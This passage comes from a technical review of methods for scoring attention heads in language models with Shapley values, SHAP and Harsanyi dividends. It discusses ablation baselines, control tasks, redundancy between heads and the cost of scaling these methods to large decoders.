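|---|---|---|
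| Player | A head | A measurement of a head |
| Payoff | Performance on a set of examples | A classifier's output for one example |
| How a player is removed | Its gate closes in the language model | Its measurement is replaced in the classifier's input |
| Effect on the language model | Can change its output | None |

SHAP values also take much less computation, because the language model runs only once per example and only the small classifier runs again for each coalition.

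### Predicting correct answers

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, predicted whether a language model had answered a question correctly from how widely each head spread its attention. For each head $k$, they calculated

$$\bar H_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2\Big)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in a section of the text, such as the answer. A head that puts all its attention on one token scores 0, and a head that divides it equally among ten scores 0.9.

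This quantity also measures how easily a small change in the underlying scores would shift the attention weights. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesised that training stabilises the attention patterns behind familiar facts, so that widely spread attention suggests a poorly grounded answer. They compared successive training checkpoints of the small model OLMo-2-1B. On the questions the model had learned best between checkpoints, $\bar H_k$ fell relative to other questions, by an average of only 0.0035.

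For the main test, they used five models with 448 to 4,096 heads and trained a logistic regression on the heads' scores:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k \beta_k \bar H_k\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability, and $\beta_k$ is the weight on head $k$. The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance). On new questions from the training dataset, the average AUROC was 0.867, almost the same as for a classifier trained on the model's final-layer vectors (0.868). On other datasets it fell to about 0.74. A plain average over all heads, with no training, reached 0.736.

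The trained weights were therefore useful only on the dataset they came from, so a SHAP ranking based on them may not apply to other questions. The most general SHAP result is that the important heads were mostly in the middle layers, on average between about 33% and 57% of the way through the network.

Still, the same information may also exist elsewhere. When Ostmeier and colleagues started with the last layer and added earlier ones five at a time, performance stopped improving well before they had included every layer. Their training method also pushes unneeded weights to zero. If two heads have nearly identical scores, it may keep only one, and the other gets a SHAP value of zero despite being just as informative. They did not remove any heads from the language models, so they have no evidence about which heads the models need to answer correctly.

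### Classifying code completions

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, studied three StarCoder2 models, which write code. The models had to fill in missing pieces of Java, such as a variable name, a string or the end of a line. The classifier then had to tell correct completions from incorrect ones:

1. Record every head's attention weights over 256 tokens and treat them as an image.
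2. Train a vision model to reconstruct such images with half of each hidden, and use its internal summary to describe each image.
3. For each head separately, group similar summaries into clusters, so that each cluster represents a recurring attention pattern.
4. Give a decision-tree classifier the cluster label of every head, 720 to 1,920 labels in all, and train it to predict whether the completion is correct.

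Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them correct, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 55% to 60% for variable names and strings, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model. In each task, a few heads had large SHAP values, and these heads differed between tasks. For the harder tasks, the SHAP values explain a classifier only slightly better than guessing.

### Informative heads and used heads

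Suppose an unfamiliar question makes one head spread its attention widely, but later layers do not use that head's output. Its attention would help a classifier predict when the model's answer is wrong, so the head could have a large SHAP value in that classifier. Its Shapley head value would still be zero, because closing its gate would not change the model's output.

Conversely, a head that always attends to the previous token may be essential to the model, but if its pattern never changes, it can't help a classifier tell right answers from wrong ones. In Katzy and colleagues' method, such a head would have the same cluster label every time and a SHAP value of zero.

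The stereotype detectors fall between these cases because Ma and colleagues removed heads from the language model itself, but used the accuracy of a classifier trained on top of it as the payoff. A high value therefore shows that a head supplies information to the classifier, but not that the model uses this information when it predicts words. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* found that the top neurons were crucial for detecting stereotypes, but setting them to zero in the language models barely reduced the models' preference for stereotypes.

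Katzy and colleagues tested the difference for code by setting heads chosen by SHAP value to zero in the language model. They removed between 1 and 800 heads and measured the effect on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Removing a few heads with extreme SHAP values improved the results, with a net gain of up to 271 correct completions for line endings in the largest model and 112 for strings in the smallest. Removing more suddenly made every correct completion wrong. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened for strings after removing the 200 heads with the most positive values or the 100 with the most negative. Removing random heads, or heads with SHAP values near zero, caused only a gradual decline.

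The size of a SHAP value therefore gave some indication of which heads the model used, but its sign did not show whether a head helped or harmed. Removing a few heads from either end of the ranking could raise accuracy, whereas if the sign were reliable, removing heads associated with correct completions should have lowered it from the start. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits in the model, and that the collapse comes when the last working circuit breaks, but they have not tested this. The layers of the removed heads may also matter, so removing random heads from the same layers would be a better comparison.

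The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because Katzy and colleagues chose the test completions so that half were wrong. They report a gain in accuracy of up to 13.6%, which matches 271 out of 2,000 completions. Suppose a model normally gets 80% right. If the intervention corrects 27.1% of its errors and breaks nothing, it gains 271 completions in the test, but the model's normal accuracy rises by only 5.4 points. If it corrects 37.1% of the errors but breaks 10% of the correct completions, the net gain in the test is the same, but normal accuracy falls by 0.6 points.

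## What does a high score show, and what can it not show?

A high Shapley value shows that, averaged over coalitions, a model does better on a task when a particular head is on. Researchers often want to conclude more, for instance that the head encodes subject-verb agreement. To get from the score to that conclusion, they need four premises:

1. Closing the head's gate takes away the information the head supplies and does no other damage.
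2. The head did this job before anyone trained the model on the task.
3. A model can do well on the task only by using the property.
4. The head's average contribution is a fair summary of how it works with other heads.

Pruning doesn't depend on these premises, because a researcher can delete the heads and measure the accuracy of the remaining model.

### Zero, average and swapped outputs

Closing a gate replaces a head's output with zero, which may be very different from its normal output. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector to every token, plus a small part that varies with the text. The later layers adapted to the constant part during training. Closing the gate removes both parts, so accuracy can fall even if the varying part is useless. The Shapley value is more prone to this problem than a score based on deleting one head, because it gives most of its weight to coalitions that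 lack many heads.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for input features. Its example is a model trained on data in which the third feature is always the product of the first two. To value the first two without the third, a method such as KernelSHAP takes a third value from another example. The model then receives a combination that never occurs in the data, and the scores depend partly on its response. According to Kumar and colleagues, Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminate on real data but look fair in the explanations.

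Mean ablation and activation patching are two common alternatives to setting a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, which keeps the part that is the same across texts. Activation patching, or swapping, inserts the output that the same head produced for another text, so the later layers receive a realistic output with the wrong content.

The best stand-in isn't obvious. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared several for missing inputs in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, using functions whose correct Shapley values they could work out. Setting missing inputs to zero gave 82.9% of the inputs a correct value, and setting them to their average gave 72.6%. Stand-ins learned for each input gave 100%, but the researchers' definition of a correct value shares the assumption behind their learning method.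 In a separate test on images, zero did worse than the average on handwritten digits but better on small photographs.

The choice of stand-in for a missing player can even change the sign of a Shapley value. One function that Ren and colleagues tested contains the term $-1.98\,p\,(q - 0.94)$, where $p$ and $q$ are inputs that both equal 1. If zero stands in for a missing input, $p$ adds 1.86 when $q$ is missing and −0.12 when $q$ is present, so its Shapley value is +0.87. But the neutral value of $q$ is 0.94, which makes the term zero. If 0.94 stands in for $q$ instead, the Shapley value of $p$ is −0.06. The same could happen to a head whose effect depends on how far another head's output is from its usual level.

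Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared zeroing and swapping in two decoders, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They mostly studied whole attention layers and feed-forward blocks, of which GPT-2 small has 24 in total. For each component $g$, they calculated

$$ST_{\text{swap}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap},g})^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero},g})^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

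$Y$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a chosen wrong one, and the other two terms are the same quantity after swapping or zeroing the component's output. The interventions changed that output only at the last token before the answer. Each task had 500 pairs of prompts, matched partly on $Y$.

On a factual recall task, GPT-2's first feed-forward block ranked ninth when scored by zeroing its output and first by the score that Guo and colleagues propose. Replacing the block's output with its output from another prompt had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it (about 0.18 against about 0.08). For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from the model's top prediction to its 95th. Swapping also did more harm than mean ablation. But in a task about which of two people receives something, zeroing the same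 block did more harm than swapping.

The ranking by zeroing was also a poor guide to removing many blocks at once. Keeping only its top two blocks and zeroing the other 22 gave 57.4% accuracy on factual recall, while keeping the top two from the proposed ranking gave 70.0%. A low score from zeroing therefore doesn't show that a component carries no information about the answer.

Swapping can also test more directly what a component encodes. Guo and colleagues chose second prompts that shared either the fact's subject or its relation, such as "is a citizen of". For the first feed-forward block, the effect of swapping was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when the subject was the same and 0.081 when the relation was the same. The block therefore mostly passes on the relation. For the tenth attention layer, sharing the subject reduced the effect from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing the relation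 made little difference. A similar experiment on BERT could swap a head's output between sentences whose subjects have the same or different grammatical number.

Shapley values for heads could be calculated by replacing the outputs of removed heads with their averages instead of zeros, with almost no extra computation. In Held and Yang's XNLI game, this would hardly change the total to divide among the heads. If every head gave its average output, the classifier would receive the same vector for every sentence pair, as it does with zeros, and so would always give the same answer. Any large difference between the two sets of Shapley values would therefore come from the choice of replacement.

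### Did fine-tuning create the result?

A Shapley head value describes the whole system that produced the accuracy, including the classifier and any changes to the encoder. This suited Held and Yang, who wanted to improve that system. But Fekete and Bjerva were interested in pretraining, and they argue that a LoRA adapter only emphasises information already in the original weights. They support this claim by citing the paper that introduced LoRA, but do not test it.

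LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, which it trains:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The adapter's low rank limits how many new directions it can use, but not how it uses them. Even if $A$ has one row and $B$ has one column, the adapter can pick up a feature of the token vector that $W$ ignored and pass it on to the next step. The training pairs covered every construction, so the adapter had plenty of opportunity to learn them. A head could gain a high Shapley value for a construction it did not help with in the pretrained model, or take over a job that another head did there.

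Training can change a ranking, as the work on stereotypes showed by comparing frozen and trained encoders. That study trained the encoder's own weights, so training an adapter instead might change the ranking less.

One check is to train the adapter on some constructions and score the heads on others. Another is to train the same adapter on an encoder with random weights, to see how much accuracy training can create without pretrained knowledge. The cleanest option is to remove the adapter and the classifier, so that no further training is needed. BERT's own predictions of masked words can score both sentences in a pair, and $V$ can be the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. This takes many more passes, because the model has to predict each word separately.

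### Control tasks

A model can often solve a task without using the property the task is supposed to test. A control task keeps the surface features of the original task but lacks that property. If a head scores as high on the control as on the original, its score is not evidence that it helps the model use the property.

Ma, Wang and colleagues found that many of the top heads in their attention-based rankings linked words that often occur together, whether or not the words were grammatically related.

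The first control task changes the form of one word, for example turning "introduced legislation" into "introduction legislation". This breaks the grammatical relation but keeps nearly the same pair of words. The second task labels two unrelated words in a sentence as related.

After giving less weight to heads that ranked high on these controls, the researchers tested the new rankings on sentences in which the related words rarely occur together. The top five heads found the right word more often than before, by 9.2 percentage points in BERT and 4.1 in RoBERTa, and did no worse on ordinary sentences. Correlations between different methods' rankings of the heads rose by more than 0.1. Rankings from different kinds of sentence, such as short and long ones, also became more alike, and their lowest correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.75.

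These methods do not use Shapley values, but Shapley values have no built-in protection against the problem. "This sketch" is much more common than "this sketches", so a head that tracks common word pairs can raise accuracy on determiner-noun agreement without tracking number. Additivity gives a neat way to correct for this:

$$\varphi_h(V_T - V_C) = \varphi_h(V_T) - \varphi_h(V_C)$$

$V_T$ is the game for the task and $V_C$ is the game for the control. Subtracting a head's value in $V_C$ from its value in $V_T$ gives its Shapley value in a game whose payoff is task accuracy minus control accuracy. Both games must use the same encoder, so training a separate adapter for the control would make the comparison invalid. If $V$ depends on a trained classifier, even the difference shows only that a head supplies information to that classifier, and the language model itself may not use that information.

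### Redundancy and synergy

A head's Shapley value can't show whether the head duplicates other heads or depends on them. Suppose either of two heads raises accuracy by 0.20 alone, and both together raise it by the same 0.20. Each has a Shapley value of 0.10. Two heads that have no effect alone but raise accuracy by 0.20 together also have Shapley values of 0.10 each. Deleting one head leaves accuracy unchanged in the first case and lowers it by the full 0.20 in the second.

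The Harsanyi dividend tells these cases apart. It measures what a coalition achieves beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

$$w(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, V(T)$$

For two heads, this is $V(ab) - V(a) - V(b)$, which is −0.20 for the duplicates and +0.20 for the heads that need each other. In the three-head game, the dividends are:

| Coalition | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
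|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

They add up to 0.16, the value of the full model. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition, so

$$\varphi_a = 0.20 - \frac{0.20}{2} - \frac{0.04}{2} + \frac{0.04}{3} = 0.093$$

The pairwise interaction is a related measure that depends on which other heads are on. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, define it as

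$$I_{ab}(T) = V(T \cup \{a,b\}) - V(T \cup \{a\}) - V(T \cup \{b\}) + V(T)$$

The interaction between heads $a$ and $b$ is −0.20 when $c$ is off and −0.16 when $c$ is on. Chang and colleagues prove that a player's Shapley value is what it achieves alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with the other players. Head $a$ achieves 0.20 alone and the weighted sum of its interactions is −0.107, so its Shapley value is 0.093.

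Measuring the interaction between every pair of BERT's heads, with all the other heads on, would take 10,441 evaluations: one for the full model, 144 with one head off and 10,296 with two off. Sampling 100 random orders takes more evaluations than this. A strongly negative interaction would be good evidence that the two heads are duplicates.

But a negative interaction doesn't always mean that two heads do the same job. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so two helpful heads may interact negatively simply because either is enough to get most answers right. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that levels off:

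$$10\,\sigma(7x_1 + 6x_2) + 10\,\sigma(2x_3 + 0.1x_4)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and each $x$ is 1 if the player is present and 0 otherwise. Player 1 has a much larger coefficient than player 3 but a smaller Shapley value (2.51 versus 3.73), because player 2 can also push the first curve almost to its limit and so shares the credit with player 1.

The choice of payoff also affects what the sign of a Harsanyi dividend means. In a May 2026 study, Bouchaffra calculates these dividends for heads in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, valuing a coalition by the entropy of its heads' attention patterns on 500 mathematics problems, not by the model's accuracy. With this payoff, a pair's dividend is the information the two heads share, so redundancy makes it positive rather than negative. Bouchaffra found negative dividends for every group of three heads tested, and interprets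 these as redundancy too.

These results may reflect the sample size more than the heads. Nearly every pair in BERT's first layer has a dividend of 6.215, which is $\ln 500$, the highest entropy that 500 examples can give. A head reaches this limit if its pattern differs for every example, and any two such heads appear to share all their information even if they are unrelated.

The published three-head example from GPT-2 fits the same explanation. If two of the heads are at the limit, the group's dividend is minus the entropy of the third. The reported dividend is −5.403. The group includes a head with unusually low entropy, and the lowest dividends for pairs are about 5.4. Even if this explanation is wrong, a game that doesn't measure accuracy can't show whether heads are redundant for a task.

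### Do the axioms justify the average?

Each marginal contribution is a causal effect because it measures how accuracy changes when a researcher opens one gate in a particular incomplete model. The Shapley value is a weighted average of many such effects. The weights come from axioms for dividing a payoff fairly and do not reflect how often anyone uses each incomplete model. Satisfying those axioms therefore does not make the average the right causal quantity for a claim about the intact model.

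Kumar and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is unique only if one accepts symmetry, the null player condition and additivity together. If we drop any one of these conditions, another rule satisfies the other two. Scores also depend on what counts as a separate player. If we treat the duplicates $a$ and $b$ as one player without changing the model, the value of $c$ changes from −0.027 to −0.02, and the duplicates' total falls from 0.187 to 0.18.

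Two papers criticize Shapley values for input features more strongly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some true-or-false functions, an irrelevant feature can have a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that explains the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the values mislead because their calculation includes coalitions that should not count.

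By a similar definition, head $c$ is irrelevant, because no minimal set of heads that matches the full model's accuracy includes it. Its Shapley value is still −0.027. How much the objection matters for heads depends on the researcher's purpose, because this value would be misleading in a list of the heads the model needs but useful in a search for heads to prune.

One response, proposed by Frye and colleagues (2019), is to drop the symmetry axiom and use only orders in which causes come before their effects. For heads, this could mean adding the lower layers first, so that the lowest of several duplicates in different layers would get all the credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend heavily on what the researcher already knows about the causes.

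Chang and colleagues instead give up efficiency, because a fixed total forces players that can replace each other to share credit. In their example, each group earns only as much as its best member. One group has three players who can each earn 6 and one who can earn 7, and the other has three who can each earn 1 and one who can earn 4. The player who can earn 7 has a Shapley value of 2.5, lower than the 3.25 of the player who can earn 4. Their rule leaves negative interactions out of the sum, which gives these two players 7 and 4. In the three-head game, this rule gives the same scores as Catav and colleagues' largest contribution, so it also fails to identify $c$ as harmful.

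The best argument for the Shapley value is that it divides the whole result among the heads, and its sign shows whether each head raises or lowers that result. A researcher can therefore add up the values of the heads in each layer and report each layer's share of the total, which leave-one-out scores do not allow. Fekete and Bjerva also value the sign, and note that the method works directly with measures such as accuracy, which have no useful gradient.

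This defence supports the Shapley value as a way to divide credit. The value is less helpful for claims about a single head, because the efficiency property lowers the scores of duplicate heads, and a head's score can differ in sign from the effect of deleting it. For such claims, the head's effect in a few specified coalitions would be more informative than its average effect over all coalitions.

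### Decoders with thousands of heads

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, about seven times as many as BERT, so each random order takes about seven times as many evaluations. Each evaluation also takes more compute because the model is much larger. If the total divided among the heads stays the same, the average head's share is a seventh as large and so harder to distinguish from zero. Estimating that share with the same relative precision takes about 50 times as many orders, or 360 times as many evaluations, if the marginal contributions vary as much as they do in BERT. If their variation shrinks in proportion to the shares, seven times as many evaluations are enough.

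Essential heads, like the one Mishra may have found in a small Qwen model, make the problem worse. Suppose a model gets nothing right unless $k$ particular heads are all on. In a random order, any other head comes after all $k$ of them with probability $1/(k+1)$, and otherwise it adds nothing. With nine essential heads, 90% of the samples for every other head are zero.

Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, made the problem manageable by using fewer players. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They treated heads that share keys and values as one player, which gave eight players per layer, and analysed each layer separately. A layer then has only 256 coalitions, so Llama's 32 layers have 8,192 in total. The payoff was the log odds of the correct answer,

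$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for that answer. Accuracy did not distinguish the coalitions well enough. Instead of setting missing heads to zero, they made them spread their attention evenly over the tokens.

Most of the Harsanyi dividends were close to zero, a few were clearly positive and some were negative. Qu and colleagues then left the coalition with the highest dividend in each layer unchanged and weakened unusually strong attention in the other heads. Llama's average accuracy on eight text classification tests rose from 66.5% to 77.0%. About 4 points of this gain came from one test, where accuracy rose from 11.6% to 43.8%.

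On five multiple-choice tests, the model did worse with the same change made to every head than with no change, so sparing some heads matters. But the researchers did not try sparing a random group, which would have tested whether the dividends picked the right heads. They also tried zeroing missing heads instead of spreading their attention, and final accuracy changed by at most 0.35 points on six tests. This shows little about the dividends, because they affect accuracy only through the choice of heads to spare.

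The same measurements are enough to compute exact Shapley values for the eight players in each layer, because each coalition's dividend only has to be split equally among its members. These values would still miss duplicates in different layers.

Bouchaffra scored all 704 heads of TinyLlama and found the highest scores in layers 8 to 16, but these scores also come from attention entropies. Other studies of large decoders use whole layers or parts of LoRA updates as players, or remove one head at a time. None of these studies gives every head in a large decoder its own Shapley value based on the model's performance.
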